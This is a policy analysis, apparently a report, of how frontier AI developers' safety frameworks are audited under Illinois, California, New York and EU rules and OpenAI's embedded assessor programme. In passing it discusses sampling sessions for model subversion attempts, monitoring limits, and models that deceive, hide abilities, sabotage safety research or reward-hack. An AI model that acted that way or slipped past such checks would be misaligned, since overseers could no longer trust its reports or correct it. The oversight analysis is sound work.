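One confirmed subversion attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but no number of clean records can prove it. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempts. If models attempted subversion in 3 of every 10,000 sessions, a sample that size would still contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With a million sessions in total, Apollo could not confidently rule out a few hundred attempts. It could report that it found no evidence against the claim, which is weaker than confirming it.

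METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, so it has more freedom than Apollo but no fixed claim to test. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's planned six-week study of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

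As the companies describe them, none of these assignments is a review of whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the assignments support its commitment under the White House Accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak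 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Those restrictions limit what Apollo can establish about its third claim, because staff may be the first to notice a model behaving strangely. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work itself but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September.

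### Why a careful developer can fail and a careless one pass

Two hypothetical developers have equally capable models. Without special safeguards, each model raises an untrained group's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 2% to 10%. Developer A's framework requires stronger safeguards only when the chance reaches 50%. Developer B's framework requires them at 5% and commits the company to running tests every three months.

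Developers A and B both measure 10%. A adds no safeguards and releases its model. B adds safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the extra help, which lowers the chance to 2.8%, but it runs one round of tests three days late. A strict compliance reviewer would pass A and fail B, although A's model is far more useful to an attacker.

Real frameworks seldom contain percentages, but a threshold stated in words can be just as lax. A reviewer could treat B more fairly by grading each commitment separately and explaining that the delay was minor. A's assessment would not change, because A kept every commitment. Readers would learn that A's threshold is lax only by comparing it with something outside A's framework.

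Homewood and colleagues leave that comparison to an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its implementation would control the risk. A reviewer who read only the two published frameworks would prefer B's but could not tell whether B ever ran its tests. Reading A's threshold would be enough to decide whether to trust A, but the same decision about B would require both kinds of review.

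### Outsiders' criteria for adequacy

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, contains one of the first sets of criteria for judging whether a framework is adequate. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators. Two criteria concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptable and continue to do so as risks change. Three concern whether the company is likely to follow the framework, and the last two concern openness and outside scrutiny. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested that the grading could be done through surveys, by expert panels or by auditors.

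SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, publishes scores that compare companies' frameworks with risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. In late 2025, SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. It calculated that a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 52%.

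The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, eight independent reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, which also covered current harms and information sharing. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

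| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

Of three Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba received a D−. All these grades were given before Anthropic and Google revised their frameworks in 2026.

The two graders ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, partly because SaferAI scored the frameworks and the Institute scored the companies. A letter or percentage alone doesn't show this difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking whether auditors who receive the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and the same check would help here.

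A developer could also dispute the scale. If the best practice of twelve companies scores 52%, SaferAI may be asking for methods that nobody has shown to work for AI. SaferAI argues that dangerous industries already manage risk this way. That is a good reason to want explicit limits on risk, but a weaker reason to expect reliable estimates, because AI developers lack the long accident record that aviation can calculate from.

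Both graders depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company with sound but secret practices loses marks. The Institute sends companies a questionnaire, which helps only those that answer. It also chooses the indicators and the reviewers, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A developer that opposes a pause can reasonably ask how another panel would have marked the same evidence, though that doesn't make the Institute's grades wrong.

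SaferAI and the Institute would not meet the IAASB's test for established criteria. The developers do not meet it either, and they have more to gain from a lenient standard.

The people proposing the criteria also overlap with the people who apply them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more work of the kind their organisations do. Three of the four organisations now have assessors' agreements with OpenAI. According to the paper, its contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. Its proposals for managing conflicts of interest include public registers of auditors' financial interests, limits on how much an auditor may earn from one client, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

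## Laws that make a developer's own framework binding

A developer that broke its own safety framework used to risk little more than criticism. California, New York and Illinois now legally require developers to follow their frameworks if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The three laws use nearly the same words, but only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check that developers comply. The other two states rely on self-reporting, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

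### What an Illinois auditor will measure against

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Commentators disagree about what the auditor will test. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes a narrower check that the developer followed its own published framework.

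Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The auditor tests "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and so measures the developer against a legal duty that includes following its own framework. The history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendment, so the Senate's wording became law.

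Section 10 also contains duties set by the statute itself rather than by a company's framework, and NYU Stern's reading omits all of them. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must issue a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

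Levi and colleagues read the scope of the audit too broadly, because the duties to report safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers and file a disclosure statement are in other sections. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* comes closest when it describes an audit of the Act's framework requirements. A late incident report to the state is outside the audit unless the company's framework promises to meet the state's 72-hour deadline, in which case the audit covers it as a breach of the framework.

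One duty in Section 10 could lead an auditor to examine more than whether a developer followed its own procedures. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards make misuse by weapon-builders very unlikely, while its own tests show that users get around them in an afternoon. An auditor could report a deviation from Section 10 even if the company had followed every step of its framework.

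Otherwise, the auditor takes the company's thresholds as given. The hypothetical Developer A, whose framework required stronger safeguards only at a 50% chance of a dangerous pathogen, would pass because Section 10 requires thresholds but doesn't specify where to set them. Developer B, which ran one round of tests three days late, would probably pass too, because the Illinois audit is more lenient about such a delay than a strict compliance review would be. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes only material deviations.

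### Auditing standards for a subject that has none

The Act requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules that the profession's national institute issues for audits of private companies' financial statements. They govern how auditors plan their work, gather evidence, supervise staff and stay independent. A separate body of accounting principles covers how a company should value its stock or record a lease, and the auditor checks the accounts against those principles.

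Frontier AI has no equivalent of either. An auditor could take the procedural half from the ISO guidelines or the IAASB's general assurance standard, both of which apply to many subjects. But the IAASB's presumption in favour of legal criteria would probably cover only the ten topics, not the promises the company chose to make under each one.

An auditor who followed the IAASB's standard would therefore have to examine those promises one by one. Some would fail, such as statements that a company "may" consult outside experts, which NYU Stern also considers impossible to audit. The auditor could exclude such statements from the opinion or turn down the job, since the Illinois law that requires developers to hire an auditor doesn't require any firm to accept.

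Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, arguing that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern considers this objection weak, because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit does not require anyone to judge whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

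That reply works for commitments such as testing a model every three months, which an auditor can check from dated records. It works less well for a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, because the auditor needs some standard for what is appropriate. The Act does not direct any agency to write one. NYU Stern suggests that the state's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance. Without it, the first few auditors, hired by the companies they audit, will largely define the practice themselves.

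The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on site and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor signs a report that describes the method, the evidence and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state attorney general can also demand a copy, which may be redacted too.

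Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law penalizes a developer for skipping the audit, making misleading statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework, but not for receiving a critical audit report. The report's main legal use is therefore as a lead for the attorney general on possible violations. For the smallest company the law covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation is 0.6% of that revenue.

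### California and New York

The ten topics come from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires the same kind of framework but no audit. One topic is how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, which a company could arguably cover by explaining that it uses them when it sees fit. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework.

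California's legislature found that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardises the list of topics but not the commitments, so the same conduct can be lawful for one company and unlawful for another. For example, developers A and B might each release, without safeguards, a model that gives an untrained group a 10% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. If B's framework requires safeguards at 5% and A's doesn't require them even at 10%, only B breaks the law. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid specific promises, since each one adds to what the state can penalise.

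The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. These thresholds determine only which dangers the framework must address. Unlike the aviation and nuclear limits described earlier, the laws do not state how likely such an incident may be before a company has to stop.

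New York's law goes slightly further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could therefore define how much detail is enough without going back to the legislature. It may also consider requiring companies to publish more or to send it their frameworks.

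New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, with an audit requirement like the one in Illinois. NYU Stern reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Some summaries still describe the old wording. Levi and colleagues, for example, give New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, but the amended text puts it at 50.

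### California's verifiers and registered auditors

In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved one of them, SB 813, on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). The law sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises "independent verification organizations" with suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says working groups will collect views from interested parties to help identify AI safety standards.

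The criterion depends on the kind of assessment. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes the law as governing how these organisations assess AI systems for compliance with state law. An earlier version of the law, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, distinguished that kind of audit from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". For a frontier developer, state law includes SB 53, so an audit against state law checks the developer against its own framework. A standard from the working groups would be new in American law, as a criterion for frontier models that the audited company had not written alone. But a developer that expected to fail could choose not to take part.

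AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors. When it was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that it "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". It sets standards for auditors' conduct, including transparency, confidentiality and ethics, and the version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) prohibited conflicts of interest. The law could make an auditor's opinion more trustworthy, but it does not change the standard the company is audited against.

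### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act itself requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. One way to show compliance is to sign and follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

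Like the American laws, the safety chapter requires a framework, but it specifies more of the content. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and it may also include estimates of risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. The company must also justify the tiers and explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable. Under these rules, Google might have to explain what it would measure to apply the phrase "at severe scale" in its threshold for weapons.

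The Code also requires companies to review regularly whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they are complying with them. Companies conduct these reviews themselves but must send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents and test a model. The Commission can require stronger safeguards and, as a last resort, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois.

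Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets an acceptable level of risk, so developer A could submit its 50% threshold to EU officials as well. But those officials could ask A to justify the figure and, if unconvinced, conclude that A had failed to mitigate systemic risk. An Illinois attorney general who thought the same figure reckless would have no clear provision of the state's Act to cite, as long as A had described its threshold honestly and kept to it.

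### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignores its auditor faces no penalty under the accord. The controls are the companies' own, so an auditor is in much the same position as one who works from a safety framework.

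The accord could still have an indirect legal effect, because a company that falsely claimed to have had its safety controls audited might breach California's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, however, because Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires both incident reporting and independent audits.

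### How much each measure fixes

A law can set the topics a framework must cover, some minimum content for each topic, or the maximum level of risk allowed. None of the measures in this section sets that maximum.

| Measure | What the developer or auditor measures against | What it fixes | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Section 10 of the Act, including the company's own framework | Ten topics and a yearly audit | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
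| California SB 53 | The Act and the company's own framework | Ten topics | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The Act and the company's own framework | Ten topics "in detail", with room for further rules | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | State law, and possibly new safety standards | Requirements for verifiers | No one can make a developer take part | None for staying out |
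| California AB 1405 | Conduct standards for auditors | Nothing in the framework | State registry | None for developers |
| EU AI Act and Code | A legal duty to mitigate systemic risk, through the company's risk tiers | Four risks, measurable tiers and reasons for them | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | The company's internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | No one | None |

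### What happened when the legal duties were broad

The EU already has some experience with audits where the law sets a duty but leaves open how to measure compliance. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for a yearly independent audit. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a contact point, but others are very broad. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which include harm to elections and to children, and must handle reports of illegal content in a timely and objective way.

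Auditors need criteria more exact than the legal text, so the Commission's rules for these audits require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, audited services of Google and Meta. Its first reports, published in late 2024, used both the legal text and the companies' own definitions of ambiguous terms as criteria. Those definitions play the same role as the "basis of preparation" in financial reporting.

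Benchmarks of this kind make it hard to compare audits. Suppose one platform defines a timely response to a report of illegal content as one within seven days, another sets the limit at two days, and both take four. The first gets a positive opinion and the second a negative one, although their users waited equally long.

The Digital Services Act itself requires platforms to respond in time, so the Commission can reject a seven-day benchmark and open its own case without waiting for an auditor to find fault. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, after its own investigation, the Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. A platform's benchmark therefore affects its audit opinion but does not limit what the regulator may demand. Under the American frontier laws SB 53 and SB 315, a company's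 capability threshold largely affects the audit opinion and also limits the regulator.

### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the idea behind this kind of law, which they called enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted a middle way between government rules, which are often too crude for a particular company, and self-regulation, which companies can ignore. In their model, a company writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a regulator. After outside groups have had a chance to comment, the regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. An independent compliance team inside the company does most of the day-to-day enforcement, and the regulator checks that the team is doing its job. Breaking the company's rules is an offence.

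The American states have adopted only part of the model. A company writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them, but no regulator approves the rules first, and the public has no formal chance to object. Europe comes closer to the full model because the AI Office receives the framework and can challenge it, though it does not formally approve the framework before it applies.

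Braithwaite acknowledged several problems with approval. Regulators would have to review a separate rulebook for every company, companies would write rules to evade the spirit of the law, and close contact with industry could make officials too friendly to it. The burden of review is small for AI, since so few companies have frameworks. The risk of officials becoming too friendly is more serious, because few people outside the companies and the organisations they pay understand the models well enough to judge a framework.

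Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when governments have good reason to leave so much to companies. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, if the same solution suits most firms. It can prescribe a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, if it can measure that result. If it can do neither, it can require firms to study their own risks, write procedures to control them and follow those procedures. American rules on food safety and chemical plants work this way.

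Frontier AI fits the last case fairly well. Developers use different methods that change quickly, and no inspector can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that a firm's interests may differ from the public's, so a government that leaves the planning to firms still needs a way to check the quality of the plans.

The best evidence that planning rules can work comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) found that these plants cut their toxic releases more than others did, with effects that lasted up to six years. Some of the states, including Massachusetts, did not require plants to carry out their plans. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the reduction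 may reflect changes in how they reported.

That evidence applies only partly to AI. Using less of a toxic chemical can save a plant money, so a manager who has to study the problem may find reasons to act, but a developer that holds back a model loses revenue and may fall behind its rivals. Bennear could also count the chemicals released each year. Without a comparable yearly figure for catastrophic risk, a state will find it hard to tell whether its law has reduced that risk.

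Planning can also fail badly, even when a regulator approves the plan. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling had approved BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there, and gave as a contact a wildlife expert who had died several years before. In a 2009 study of mining companies, Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found that safety systems head office had designed in good faith had less effect at mines where workers and middle managers distrusted senior management.

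An Illinois auditor might catch the second kind of failure, since the Act requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls and of senior staff's authority to apply them. Catching the first kind requires someone to read the plan and ask whether it makes sense. The AI Office can do this under European law. In the United States, New York's new office is the most likely to do it, if it uses its power to require companies to submit their frameworks and hires people who can judge them.

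## How developers change their thresholds and who can object

The American frontier laws require a developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025, and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

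An auditor can classify a revision by applying the old and new texts to the same conduct. The revision tightens the framework if conduct that was allowed now violates it, and loosens the framework if conduct that was a violation is now allowed. A clarification only settles which of two readings the company meant. Many revisions do more than one of these.

| Date | Version | Tightened | Loosened | Company's main reason |
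|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for AI research | A threshold for models that can copy themselves now only prompts more tests; evaluations every six months, not three | The old threshold did not warrant stronger safeguards, and frequent tests were rushed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
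| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Public reports on safeguards | Mass persuasion dropped; competitor clause | Sharper focus on the risks that matter most |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Nothing | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Theft by staff adds little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Pledge to hold back models without adequate safeguards | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
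| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Nothing | Nothing; clarified the research threshold | Readers found two meanings |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Trustees can request outside reviews | Nothing | None given in the changelog |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Nothing | Weapons threshold, in some cases | Closer match to the danger |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Research threshold, in some cases; fewer staff see full reports | Steady progress is less alarming; some evidence is too sensitive |

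Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The same two executives decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate, so the people who apply the thresholds also propose new ones. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on" the day it takes effect, so there may be no advance notice. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder. OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework on the date printed on the document.

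### Insiders and the pledge to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic revised the security standard that protects model weights once a model may be able to help with weapons. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a government's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer required defences against, for example, a skilled engineer with no government ties who tried to copy the weights.

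Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons danger comes from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's restrictions) than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it on 31 March, when it issued the previous version. The revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The changelog does not establish whether the company's defences would have met the older wording.

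The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out alone and recommendations it will follow only under certain conditions. In exchange, it promised risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Auditors could previously check whether safeguards were in place before training continued, but now they can more often check only whether the company reported the risk candidly.

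Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Loosening a rule before it causes a conflict is better than doing so on the eve of a release. But Anthropic based the change on a prediction about competitors and had no case in which the old pledge had done harm.

### OpenAI's 2025 version and its unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a category of critical risk. It planned to deal with them through its terms of service and by monitoring use, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the European Code of Practice obliges signatories to consider. An auditor now has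 to ask which document OpenAI wants to be judged by, because its documents cover different risks.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its practices faster than the text of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level as reasons for urgency. OpenAI also said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. For its most capable training runs, it required a new system that monitors a model's output piece by piece and increases computing by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

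On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review at each stage from training to release and a ban on live internet access during frontier training. Apparently, no new version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by then. An auditor using the April 2025 version could not fail OpenAI for abandoning the new monitoring, although it may be the most important safeguard the company has added.

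### Competitor clauses

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose two rival models would each, without safeguards, raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 10%, and the attacker needs only one of them. If the first company releases its model unprotected, the second can remove its own safeguards and the chance stays at 10%. If the first company later adds safeguards, the chance is still 10% because the second model is unprotected. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds no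 risk, although together they add eight percentage points.

By contrast, one of Anthropic's promises to delay applies only if its competitors are careful. Another promise covers smaller improvements. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic also has a procedural check that an auditor could test. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, its risk report must explain the comparison and be approved by both its board and its trustees. OpenAI's proposal for thresholds shared by all leading developers would reduce the need for such clauses. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the proposal aims to keep developers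 who put safety first from falling behind because of it.

### A threshold revised the week before a release

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives an untrained group a 5% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. On 1 June the company's tests put its new model at 8%. On 10 June the board raises the threshold to 10%. The company releases the model without the safeguards on 17 June, and an auditor arrives in December.

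The company should have added safeguards under the text in force at the time of the tests, but it complied with the text in force on the day of release. Most commitments, read literally, favour the later text, because a promise to have safeguards in place before release takes effect at release. But anyone who had read the framework in May would take "pass" alone to mean that the model was below 5%. Since the IAASB treats criteria as unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users, the auditor should at least give the result under both texts.

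International accounting rules address a similar problem. A company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy must explain why the new one is better and usually restate earlier figures on the new basis, so that readers can separate a change in the business from a change in the measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is harder to compare with the previous report, because the company had since revised two thresholds, one for AI research and one for novel weapons. The report has a subsection on each change, but a reader would need to know how the newer models would have fared under the old wording to compare the two reports' conclusions.

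The latest wording of Anthropic's research threshold took effect on 8 July 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". The margin was 0.03, so the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold was crossed, and the July revision had changed the baseline.

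Then, on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock-market filing that it had determined the threshold was met. Press reports that the policy had been "activated" had left this uncertain. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The day before, Anthropic had published a system card, its safety report on a new model, in which it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. An auditor could check that the right people made the determination but would need Anthropic's forecasts to judge whether it was justified. Anthropic redacted some of those forecasts from METR's published assessment.

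Three rules would make the criterion easier to fix:

- The text in force when training starts governs that model until release, except that stricter revisions apply at once.
- A looser threshold takes effect only after a notice period, such as 60 days.
- A company that revises a threshold publishes the verdict on its current models under both texts.

Under the first rule, the 5% threshold would still apply on 17 June in the hypothetical case. The starting date has to be the start of training because a company could postpone its first test until a looser version of the framework took effect. But developers often build a new model on an old one, so the framework would have to define when training starts.

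Requiring 30 days' notice before a threshold change would have kept the older insider wording in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. However, a mistaken threshold could then delay a harmless model for weeks. A company could allow exceptions if the board approved each one and published its reasons. State law does the opposite. Illinois, for example, gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish it. In the example, the public might not learn about the 10 June revision until 10 July, 23 days after the release.

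Following the third rule takes almost no effort. Anthropic already posts marked-up comparisons for several minor versions, but its policy page lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites. Its roadmap records are better, since *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording of each retired goal, along with its date and outcome. One goal, set in February 2026, was to make internal jailbreak testing at least as good as the work of all its outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic removed that goal in October after reporting success.

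### The Midas Project's complaint

A company can also change a criterion by interpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached that level. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, violating both its framework and California's SB 53, according to Fortune (2026).

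OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), Fortune reported. OpenAI did not think the model had that ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

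Whether OpenAI broke its framework therefore depends on who interprets the text. It did if high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, but not if the trigger also requires autonomy. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. A safety framework isn't a contract, though, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company over a sentence with two reasonable meanings. An auditor could fairly refuse to judge a release solely by a clarification published with it.

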